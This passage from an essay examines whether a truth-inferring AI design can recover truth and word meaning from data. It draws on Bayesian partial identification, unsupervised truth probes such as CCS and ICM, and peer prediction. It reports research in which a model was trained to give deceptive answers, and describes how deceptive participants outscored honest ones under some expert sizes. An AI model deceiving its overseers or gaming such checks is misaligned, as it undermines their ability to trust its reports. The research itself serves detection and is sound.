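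Even perfect translation would not answer Quine, because smooth conversation was his own test of success, and two rival translation manuals could both pass it. Current systems have also been trained on many human translations, so they may have learned the manual that people already use. Learning without such examples is harder. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026), models that started out weak in the languages often failed when trained only by translating back and forth. In some of these failures, the output became unrelated to the source text.

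Systems that find the right match with no dictionary at all would provide better evidence, and researchers have done something like this with embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent texts. Similar texts get similar numbers, but two models' lists are usually incompatible. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a method called vec2vec that learns to convert one model's embeddings into another's without seeing any text in both forms. It found the right match among 8,192 candidates between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the models. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, reached 96% to 100% with a simpler linear method and only 60,000 texts. On medical records, though, vec2vec found the right match only 1% to 60% of the time for models from different families, and 0% to 72% of the time when one of the models had learned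 partly from images. Agreement between separate image and language models is weaker still. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared the ten items that each model places nearest to a given item. With clean captions, image and language models shared a little over 30% of these neighbors, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that this local agreement remains after correcting for model size, while the apparent agreement in overall structure largely disappears. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, add that sharing neighbors is a much weaker criterion than the full convergence some researchers infer from it.

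The vec2vec results are encouraging on one point, because they imply that the pattern of similarities among people's texts is distinctive enough to identify whole texts, at least for these models. If texts could be swapped while keeping all their similarities to one another, a method with no dictionary would often match them wrongly, and vec2vec rarely does.

But the texts on both sides came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, so the task was closer to matching two arrangements of the same material than to translating an unknown language. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows how much this overlap matters for one idealized type of model. Separately trained models provably learn the same embedding, up to a rotation, if their paired training examples relate the same states of the world and a further technical condition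 holds. The guarantee weakens in proportion to any mismatch between the models' pairs.

Better alignment also wouldn't guarantee that models represent which sentences are true. Two models can put "The powder dissolves in water" in exactly the same position relative to all other texts without either representing whether it is true.

### Which questions these arguments cover

Despite the objections, the case is convincing for a large class of questions. These questions use common words as most of the relevant writers use them, and many independent records bear on the answers, at least some of which are anchors, such as measurements. Examples include whether water boils at a lower temperature in La Paz, whether a powder dissolves, and whether it rained in Montreal last Tuesday. To get one of these wrong through misinterpretation, a system would need an interpretation that explains away the measurements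 as well as people's reports, and a prior odd enough to favor it. People can already answer many of these questions, though, by looking something up or taking a measurement.

The case is weaker for a claim about, for example, who started a fire in a medieval town. There may be many statements about the fire, in ordinary words, but no instrument recorded it. A model of what the chroniclers believed could then account for the statements nearly as well as a model of what happened. The case is weaker still when writers disagree about how to use the central word, or have never had to apply it to the situation being described, because taking the claim at face value then no longer identifies a single question.

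## What can more evidence not settle?

An interpretation in kilograms and one in pounds have the same likelihood, and the choice between them is harmless. In other ties, the choice affects whether a sentence is true, and collecting more of the same data can't settle it.

### How a tie survives any amount of data

The comparison between a strange reading and a plain one was a case of Bayes' rule, which for any two readings A and B and a dataset D gives

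P(A | D) / P(B | D) = P₀(A) / P₀(B) × P₀(D | A) / P₀(D | B)

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If the prior odds are 4 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 1, the posterior odds are still 4 to 1. When the records are independent, the system multiplies their likelihood ratios together, so even a billion records with a ratio of 1 each would leave the odds unchanged.

More evidence will break a tie between interpretations A and B unless the tie is almost exact. If each record were 1% more probable under A than under B, a thousand records would multiply the odds in favor of A by about 21,000.

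### Sources that are nearly always wrong

Suppose three sources answer yes or no to the same long list of claims, and each is right 90% of the time. The system doesn't know which claims are true or how reliable the sources are. It sees only the answers. If half the claims are true and the sources make their mistakes independently, the probability that all three say yes to a claim is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

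where one term covers true claims and the other covers false ones. Now swap true and false throughout, and suppose that each source is right only 10% of the time. The two terms change places and the total is still 0.365. The same thing happens with every other pattern of answers, so no number of reports can favor either reading. The swap also works if only 30% of the claims are true on the ordinary reading, because 70% are then true on the swapped one.

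The reports still rule some things out. Any two of these sources agree on 82% of claims, whereas sources that guessed at random would agree on only half. The system can therefore infer that the sources are right either 90% or 10% of the time, but it can't tell which.

People who combine answers from many online workers have the same problem. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) describes how they usually deal with it in the Dawid-Skene model, which gives each worker a fixed chance of answering correctly. They assume that every worker is right at least half the time, that the workers are on average, or that one particular worker is. This is a much weaker version of Davidson's principle of charity, and researchers likewise adopt it before looking at the answers. Medical researchers need a similar assumption when they have several tests for a disease but no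 way to confirm who has it. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* points out that someone who believed all the tests were catastrophically bad would take a positive result as a sign of health.

An anchor can have the same effect. Suppose someone verifies that a claim is true, and all three sources had said yes to it. The probability of those answers is 0.9³, or 0.729, on the ordinary reading and 0.1³, or 0.001, on the swapped one. This favors the ordinary reading by 729 to 1. Even a system that initially favored the swapped reading by 100 to 1 would now favor the ordinary one by about 7 to 1. If one of the three sources had said no, the evidence would still favor the ordinary reading by 9 to 1.

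The anchor works only if the swapped reading can't reverse the verified fact as well. Bengio and colleagues prevent that reversal in Scientist AI by defining an observation as a statement whose truth variable equals 1. But another reading could leave the verified facts alone and reverse everything else. On that reading, the sources are right 90% of the time about claims that someone has checked and 10% of the time about all others. No anchor can rule it out, so only the prior counts against it. Few people would worry about a reading this absurd, but a similar gap between checked and unchecked cases is more serious when both readings are reasonable.

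### When the verified cases miss the disagreement

Suppose a system has to work out what people mean by a "safe dose" of some drug. On the narrow reading it means less than 10 units, and on the wide reading it means less than 50. The system gives the narrow reading a prior probability of 0.8 and the wide one 0.2. Every dose whose safety anyone has verified is either below 10 units or above 50. Both readings classify these doses correctly, so even ten thousand of them would leave the probabilities unchanged. A user then asks whether 30 units is a safe dose, and the answer is yes on the wide reading and no on the narrow one.

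Now a speaker who misclassifies 5% of doses says that 30 units is safe. The probability of this remark is 0.95 on the wide reading and 0.05 on the narrow one, so the probability of the wide reading rises to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

One fallible remark helps us choose between the readings, which ten thousand verified cases could not do, because the remark concerns a dose on which the readings disagree. If a second speaker says the same, and the two speakers' errors are independent, the probability of the reading they support rises to about 0.99.

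In the sense used here, two tests are independent if, once you know whether an animal is infected, the result of one doesn't help you predict the result of the other. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a comparison of veterinary tests, explains independence this way.

Speakers often fail this condition because they learn from each other or from the same place. Suppose everyone who talks about the drug has read the same leaflet, which may contain a misprint. If the narrow reading is correct, there is a 0.3 chance that the misprint has led them all to think 30 units is safe. If the wide reading is correct, there is no such mistake. Individual speakers still slip 5% of the time. When nearly everyone calls 30 units safe, either the wide reading is correct or the narrow one is correct and the leaflet is wrong. The probability of the wide reading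 is then about

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.45

| Speakers who call 30 units safe | Wide reading, independent errors | Wide reading, possible shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None asked yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| About 950 of 1,000 | Almost 1 | 0.45 |

When speakers may share a mistake, the first one provides nearly all the evidence. People misled by the leaflet talk exactly like people who use "safe" in the wide sense, so more speakers from the same group can't help the system distinguish the two explanations, but someone who had never seen the leaflet could. If that person also called 30 units safe, the probability of the wide reading would rise from 0.45 to about 0.94, a bigger change than the last 998 readers of the leaflet produced together.

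Adding sources helps a great deal when their errors are independent. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for labeling training data with many unreliable rules, gives an upper limit on the error rate that falls exponentially as sources are added. The limit applies when the sources are independent and right more than half the time on average. By that formula, 300 such sources that each answer every question and are right 60% of the time would together be wrong in at most 0.25% of cases. If all 300 had copied one such source, they would be wrong in 40% of cases.

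So a builder with a limited budget should usually look for a verified case in the disputed range, or for speakers who learned the word separately, before collecting more text. The sources and dates in Scientist AI's communication acts might help it detect that a thousand posts appeared soon after one leaflet. But some measurements in the disputed range wouldn't help. If 30 units causes a headache and no lasting harm on both readings, measuring its effects again won't show whether people count such a dose as safe.

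### What statisticians know about this problem

Statisticians call a model partially identified when even unlimited data would narrow the answer only to a set of possible values. Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, includes the example of a trait that people or tests report imperfectly. The share of people recorded as having the trait depends on three unknowns:

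recorded share = r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − t)

Suppose a survey records 30% of people as having a trait, and researchers know only that each person, with or without the trait, had at least a 90% chance of being recorded correctly. The true share could be as low as 22%, if all the mistakes are false positives, or as high as 33%, if they are all false negatives. A survey of a million people would measure the 30% more precisely, but it would not narrow that range.

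A Bayesian analysis still assigns probabilities to the values within the range. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) shows how, by separating a quantity θ that the data reveal from the quantity γ that the researcher wants to know. With unlimited data, the posterior for γ becomes

P(γ | data) = P₀(γ | θ)

which is a prior probability, given what the data have revealed. In the safe-dose example, θ is the proportion of speakers who would call 30 units safe, and γ is the correct reading. Asking more people confirms that the proportion is 95%. Two explanations could produce that figure: the wide reading, with a prior weight of 0.2, and the narrow reading with a misprint, with a weight of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The answer of 0.45 is just the first weight divided by their sum. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes the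 general result in the same terms: the data locate a region of possible values, and the prior determines the probabilities inside it.

The statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in 1971 that "unidentifiability causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". San Martín and González (2010) quote him and describe the subject as controversial. Lindley was right in the sense that Bayes' rule still gives an answer, but whether anyone should rely on that answer depends on where the prior came from.

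Gustafson's results show that, even in partially identified models, 95% Bayesian intervals contain the true value 95% of the time when averaged over many problems, but only if the true values in those problems follow the prior distribution. For any one true value, as the data grow without limit, the interval ends up either always containing it or always missing it. If it misses, a researcher who repeated a huge study with new participants would make the same mistake again.

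The data also can't show when the interval has missed. Gustafson proved that the prior probability of a miss is the same 5% whatever value the data reveal for the quantities they can settle, so the interval is as likely to miss when the result looks ordinary as when it looks surprising.

For a truth-inferring system, 0.45 is therefore a trustworthy probability only if 0.8 and 0.3 were reasonable starting numbers. A builder could partly check them by examining other words that have both popular usage and verified cases, and counting how often nearly everyone was wrong together. That would be much better than guessing, although the disputed words might not resemble the ones that are easy to check.

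There is some disagreement about how much meaning to attach to probabilities inside the region. *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) examined a medical trial in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment. The data can never reveal how people who always refuse the treatment would have responded to it. With unlimited data, the full posterior gave the true effect a probability density typically 2.4% higher than an analysis that used only the region's boundaries. In a second example, about genes and environmental exposure, the difference was negligible.

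Using the prior properly inside the region helped more. In the trial example, it typically put about 15% more density on the true value than cutting off the original prior at the region's boundaries. But Gustafson measured this by drawing the true values from that same prior, and acknowledged that using a prior naturally helps when the test assumes it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) analyzed how Bayesian intervals differ from frequentist ones, which don't use a prior. Gustafson describes Moon and Schorfheide as more cautious about the value of the probabilities inside the region.

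Some researchers avoid the issue by trying to learn the region itself. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian posterior converges on the correct set of values as data accumulate. For the safe-dose question, that set would contain both readings.

### What unlimited computing would achieve

More compute would not break these ties. Bengio and colleagues state that the Predictor approaches the posterior for its fixed dataset as compute increases. If the posterior probability that 30 units is a safe dose is 0.45, a perfectly trained Predictor returns 0.45.

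Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the gap between the Predictor after t steps, Qₜ, and the posterior, Pₙ, falls below a limit that shrinks toward zero, for a growing proportion of the queries users ask. From this they prove a property called epistemic caution, which means that it becomes vanishingly rare for the Predictor to assign high confidence on a query when the posterior does not.

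This guarantee is useful against unfounded certainty in the Predictor, but it compares the Predictor's output with the posterior, not with the world. Suppose the system's model of the speakers treats two people who copied the same leaflet as independent, so the posterior for the wide reading is 0.99 when it should have been 0.45. A Predictor that returns 0.99 has converged perfectly and counts as cautious. Bengio and colleagues allow for this kind of failure, noting that the posterior can be mistaken because of a poor prior, a misspecified model or too little data.

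They also argue that a well-trained Predictor could judge whether a posterior lies within a given interval, even for things nobody can observe, such as intentions. It could correctly report that the probability of the wide reading is between 0.4 and 0.5. The user would then know how strongly the evidence supports that reading, but not whether 30 units is safe.

The design has a separate condition for ambiguity, which Bengio and colleagues call semantic coverage. The Predictor must not confidently exclude the reading a user intended unless the data logically require it, and it should express any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty. Convergence to the posterior doesn't ensure this. If the user intends the narrow reading and the posterior gives it only 0.01, longer training moves the Predictor toward that figure, and so closer to excluding what the user meant, even though the data don't logically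 rule it out. In such cases, semantic coverage would depend on the prior and the data rather than on the amount of computing.

### The requirement for informative data

The Scientist AI design does include a requirement about the quality of its data. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. W stands for the causal model of the world and O for everything that is potentially observable. As the number of records n grows,

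I(Dₙ; W) → I(O; W)

The dataset must eventually reveal as much about how the world works as all possible observations would. A large dataset may not meet this requirement. Suppose someone could test whether a 30-unit dose is safe, and the result would distinguish between two causal models. Even unlimited records of doses below 10 units would then not be enough.

But the requirement depends on what counts as observable. Bengio and colleagues count a statement as directly observable if it has some chance of ever entering the dataset, and they add whatever follows logically from such statements. Suppose nobody will ever verify a dose between 10 and 50 units, and everyone who discusses one relies on the leaflet. Then all possible observations would leave the wide reading at about 0.45, and a dataset that also left it there would satisfy the requirement.

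The requirement also describes a limit that no real dataset reaches, and it doesn't specify how quickly the data must become informative. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. Someone would still have to find the gaps in the data and collect the records that fill them.

Builders can sometimes make data more informative without verifying any individual claim. The foot-and-mouth study uses a method that compares at least two tests across at least two groups of animals with different infection rates. Two tests on one group give three independent frequencies but leave five unknowns (the infection rate and two kinds of accuracy for each test). A second group adds three frequencies and only one unknown, which brings both totals to six. A builder could similarly compare two reference works on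 two subjects where different proportions of the claims are true. The method requires that each source be as accurate on one subject as on the other and that the sources make their errors independently. The data would still fit equally well with true and false swapped, and ruling that out takes an anchor or an assumption that the sources are mostly right.

New kinds of observation could also decide between two equally supported readings. Davidson held that the evidence anyone could readily observe settles all the facts about meaning there are. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, suggests that findings from psycholinguistics and the neuroscience of language could also bear on what speakers mean, even though neither an interpreter nor the speakers could readily observe them. If Gross is right, two readings that fit everything people say and do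 might still differ in what they predict about how speakers' brains process a sentence. A system trained on text and ordinary measurements would have to choose between those readings without that evidence.

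## Can experiments recover truth from consistency alone?

A language model is much easier to inspect than a speaker's brain, because researchers can read every number in the network while it processes a sentence. Since 2022, several groups have searched those numbers for a representation of truth without labeling any sentences as true or false. These experiments resemble the interpreter's problem on a small scale, because the search can use little except logical relations, such as the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

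### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They worried that a model trained to imitate text will repeat people's errors, and that one trained to please human raters will make errors the raters can't detect. CCS therefore ignores the model's answers and uses its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

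1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One version is true and the other is false.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word.
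4. Train a probe, a simple formula that converts activations into a number between 0 and 1. Call its output p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible across all the questions:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also meet this condition, so the confidence penalty pushes one output in each pair toward 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

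The penalties don't determine which answers are true. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ for every question leaves both penalties unchanged, just as swapping true and false left the probability of the three sources' reports unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both labelings against the correct answers and reported the better score.

They also suggested a way to tell which group is true without an answer key. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" gives a falsehood. The group containing the joint statement is therefore the false one. But this assumes we have interpreted "and" correctly. A rival reading could swap true with false and also swap "and" with "or". On that reading, the joint statement means that at least one of the two is true, which is correct, so it belongs with the truths. The test can't rule out this reading because the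 second swap compensates for the first, as in Quine's example.

In tests on ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. These averages cover five models and leave out a sixth that had already been trained on most of the test datasets. When Burns and colleagues put absurd wrong answers in front of the questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in front of the questions had a similar effect, so the odd text may have disrupted the model's output rather than led it to give answers it internally represented as false.

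### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that a probe can satisfy CCS perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both penalties are zero.

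The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that they could be simple functions of the activations. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each one. CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. In many of the 50 training runs, it instead predicted with 100% accuracy which word had been added.

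They then replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen verdict from her on each review. The probes predicted Alice's verdict rather than the review's tone. A different model, with extra training in following instructions, showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

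In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The final text came without her answer. When it was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. Two simpler methods of grouping the activations mostly gave the right answer here.

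The experiment with Alice's stated verdicts is weaker evidence against recovering truth from consistency than it seems. If an expert whom everyone copies says a review is positive, that is evidence that it is positive, and a good truth-inferring system should use it. The model had no information showing that her verdicts were random. This defense doesn't apply to the experiments with bananas and sheds, or with an Alice who openly gives wrong answers.

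It is also unclear what the probes detected. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could match Alice's verdicts just by detecting which of the words "positive" and "negative" appeared twice. Both explanations fit the results equally well. The researchers could probably break this tie with prompts in which Alice calls a film wonderful or dreadful without using either label.

Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency rules to have the same problem, because a character's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that so few features would pass such tests that researchers could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

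Scientist AI would record Alice's verdict as a communication act, so its data would represent her opinion separately, unlike the data given to the models in these experiments. Verified facts would also show that opinions are sometimes wrong. But for unverified claims, experts' beliefs could still pass every consistency test, and the system would have to generalize correctly from the verified claims.

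### Probes that react to irrelevant text

A useful truth probe should also give the same answer whatever unrelated text comes before the statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. They put a relevant premise before the answer, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and measured how much it changed the probe's output. Then they replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters.

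For probes trained on questions without premises, irrelevant text often changed the output about as much as relevant text did. One of these probes, trained with correct labels on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, classified 93% of answers correctly. An unrelated sentence moved its output about 0.9 times as far as the relevant premise did, and random characters moved it slightly further than the premise. Training the same kind of probe on questions with premises reduced both ratios to between 0.5 and 0.6, still large for text that should have no effect.

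However, the probes had found something the model uses. When Schouten and colleagues altered a larger model's activations to make a premise look false, the probability the model assigned to conclusions that followed from that premise fell by about ten percentage points.

A version of the interpreter's question also applies to sentences in a prompt, which a model can either take as given or judge for itself. Schouten and colleagues found signs that instruction training makes a model more likely to take them as given, even when it would otherwise rate them false. Factual syntax would remove this ambiguity from the input by marking each premise as either a fact or something a source said. The network would still have to follow the marking and ignore irrelevant records. These probes can't show whether it would, because the models studied had no such notation.

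### Using what the model already knows about language

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It tries out true-or-false labels for a whole set of statements and looks for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

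To measure mutual predictability, ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model the other labeled statements, and records the log probability the model gives the hidden label. It adds these up over all statements. The constant α sets how heavily this sum is weighted relative to contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is that honesty is more harmless than lying and that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other similarly compares writing correct code with cheating on tests of the code. The contradiction rule requires one true claim in each pair, which leaves four possible labelings. The labels are easiest for the model to predict when the claims favoring honesty and correct code are both labeled true, and harder when both are labeled false. ICM therefore settles which group of claims is true, a question CCS left open.

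The search starts with a few random labels, often eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. Early on, it sometimes accepts a lower score to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

| Test | CCS | ICM | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Solutions to school math problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

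The TruthfulQA result is especially encouraging because the benchmark's questions have popular false answers, so a method that only recovered what most people say should do badly on it. However, Wen and colleagues had no access to the models' original training data, so they could not rule out that it included some of the test data.

But ICM doesn't recover truth from consistency alone. Dropping the contradiction rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, so the results depended mostly on the model's predictions, and therefore on what it had already learned about how people use words like "true". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) likewise treats the pretrained model as a prior in such methods, and describes the full training process as semi-supervised even though the final step uses no labels. ICM is like a field linguist who already speaks the language. Scientist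 AI would not start from a pretrained model, so it could not rely on this prior knowledge.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model linked good poems with the sun.

### Three harder tests

Standard benchmarks may make these methods look better than they are. The statements in these benchmarks usually have no feature more prominent than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. They tested several methods on pretrained Llama 3.1 models, but replaced ICM with a related method that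 takes less compute.

In the test with prominent distractions, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a math problem when the text also gave a professor's answer, which was right only half the time. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed countering such distractions by adjusting the activations separately within groups of similar examples, but Canavan and colleagues found that this made no appreciable difference.

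Another experiment used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

In another test, the methods had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were all or almost all safe. Canavan and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. The only method that scored above 0.75 was a probe trained instead on correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model.

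This probe comes closest to what Scientist AI would do, because it was trained on verified facts and then tested on claims of a very different kind. It worked to some extent on malicious commands, which is surprising and hopeful. But on the PolitiFact statements it followed political leaning, as most of the other probes did. Comparisons of numbers have no political leaning, so they can't teach a probe to ignore it, just as verified doses outside the disputed range couldn't settle what "safe" meant. Scientist AI's verified facts would be much more varied, and they would shape the whole network instead of a small probe added afterward. We don't know how much this would help.

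For the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political value statements, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong ones low, and value statements in between. But every method that used no labels for the task spread its scores almost as widely for the value statements as for the math, as if both had right answers. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture was unrealistic and that some methods had only learned to distinguish the two datasets. Scientist AI's rules would exclude such statements, but its builders would have to apply those rules before asking for a probability.

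### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

The methods so far look for consistency within one model. Peer prediction, which economists developed to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them, looks for it among several. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer the expert read earns

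log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

An answer's author earns about 0.92 (using natural logarithms) if reading the answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, and loses about 0.69 if it lowers the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1. Qiu and colleagues reason that someone who knows the right answer can often guess where others will go wrong, so informed answers should be more useful.

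When all the participants and the expert start with the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives anyone a larger reward. Qiu and colleagues extend an approximate version of this result to participants with different priors, provided there are enough of them.

But the theorem defines an honest answer as the one a participant privately holds, whether or not it is correct. Models that have the same misconception can answer honestly and still predict each other very well. Other equilibria can also score as high as the honest one. For example, if every participant swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert expected this, the scores would stay the same.

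In practice, the method corrected deliberate deception well. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores from an expert with only 135 million parameters. The model regained most of its lost accuracy. But when at least half of the participants were deceptive and the expert had 7 billion parameters, the deceivers scored higher than the honest participants. With that many deceivers, the method worked better when the expert was smaller.

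The scores were a much less dependable guide to correctness. Across topics within mathematics, their correlation with accuracy was 0.80, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. These results suggest using peer prediction to check whether a source is sincere, though a truth-inferring system would still need another way to check whether sincere sources are right.

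### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking many models and taking the most common answer has a similar weakness. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) reports that polling gave no consistent improvement on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation. Polling works well in mathematics and programming, where a separate check can pick out the correct answers.

The size of the problem depends on how often the models fail together. If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 91% of the time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models of roughly this accuracy and found correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69, so voting improved accuracy by less than that. As a rough illustration, if the three models were all right or all wrong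 together on 60% of questions and independent on the rest, voting would raise accuracy only to about 86%.

The correlation was even higher in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but nobody could tell which one without the answer key.

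Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more correlated errors. It also found that errors are more correlated among models from the same developer. A more sophisticated voting method doesn't necessarily help either. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu tested a method in which each voter also predicts how the others will vote. With four models judging 871 items of computer code, every version of the method did about one percentage point worse than a plain majority vote.

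Models trained on much the same text may agree only because they learned the same claims from it. A builder therefore could not validate Scientist AI just by checking that its answers agree with other models' answers, or treat those models' statements as independent sources. The system might be able to allow for this overlap itself if its records showed where each model's training data came from.

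### A missing feature and a missing fact

None of these failures shows that there is no fact about what the sentences mean. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on correct labels worked well even when Alice's opinion or a random word caused errors in probes trained without them. The activations still encoded the tone of the reviews, but consistency did not single it out. The poems are an even clearer case, because whether a poem mentions the sun is a plain fact. ICM missed it because nothing directed the search toward it.

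The methods also gave confident scores to the political value statements, which the researchers thought had no objectively correct answer. So neither finding a clear feature inside a network nor failing to find one shows whether there is a fact for it to represent.

The successes don't refute Quine either. Wen and colleagues could report a score of 90.9% only because people had already written the questions and marked the answers, using English words in their usual senses. A rival reading that differed only on other questions would have earned the same score. The experiments are better evidence about underdetermination. They show that consistency leaves too many candidates for truth, and that what a model has already learned from people can narrow them down considerably when the question is familiar. Canavan and colleagues warn that without an answer key, a method could keep failing unnoticed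 until the consequences were catastrophic.

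## What happens with contested claims?

A truth-inferring system will encounter many disputes that nobody has already sorted into matters of fact and matters of opinion. Some are about the world, some are about what a word means, and many are about both. More evidence about the world helps with the factual part, but it may not help settle what the word means.

### Banning the disputed word

The psychologist and philosopher William James described an argument about a squirrel. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel go, but they disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

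In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if people disagree about a sentence wholly because they disagree about what one of its words means. He offers a test for such disputes that doesn't require anyone to define the word.

1. Ban the disputed word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence the two sides can still disagree about, where settling that sentence would also settle the original one.
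3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something other than the word. If there isn't, it is probably just verbal.

If two people disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer, they can usually stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether the defendant stabbed the victim. But two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about without the word "planet", because they agree about Pluto's size and orbit.

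When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers recommends using subscripts to separate the meanings of the word. Suppose one person says freedom is the ability to do what you want (freedom₁), and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of your choices (freedom₂). If they agree about who has each kind and how much each is worth, they disagree only about the label. If only one of them thinks moral responsibility requires freedom₂, they have a real disagreement.

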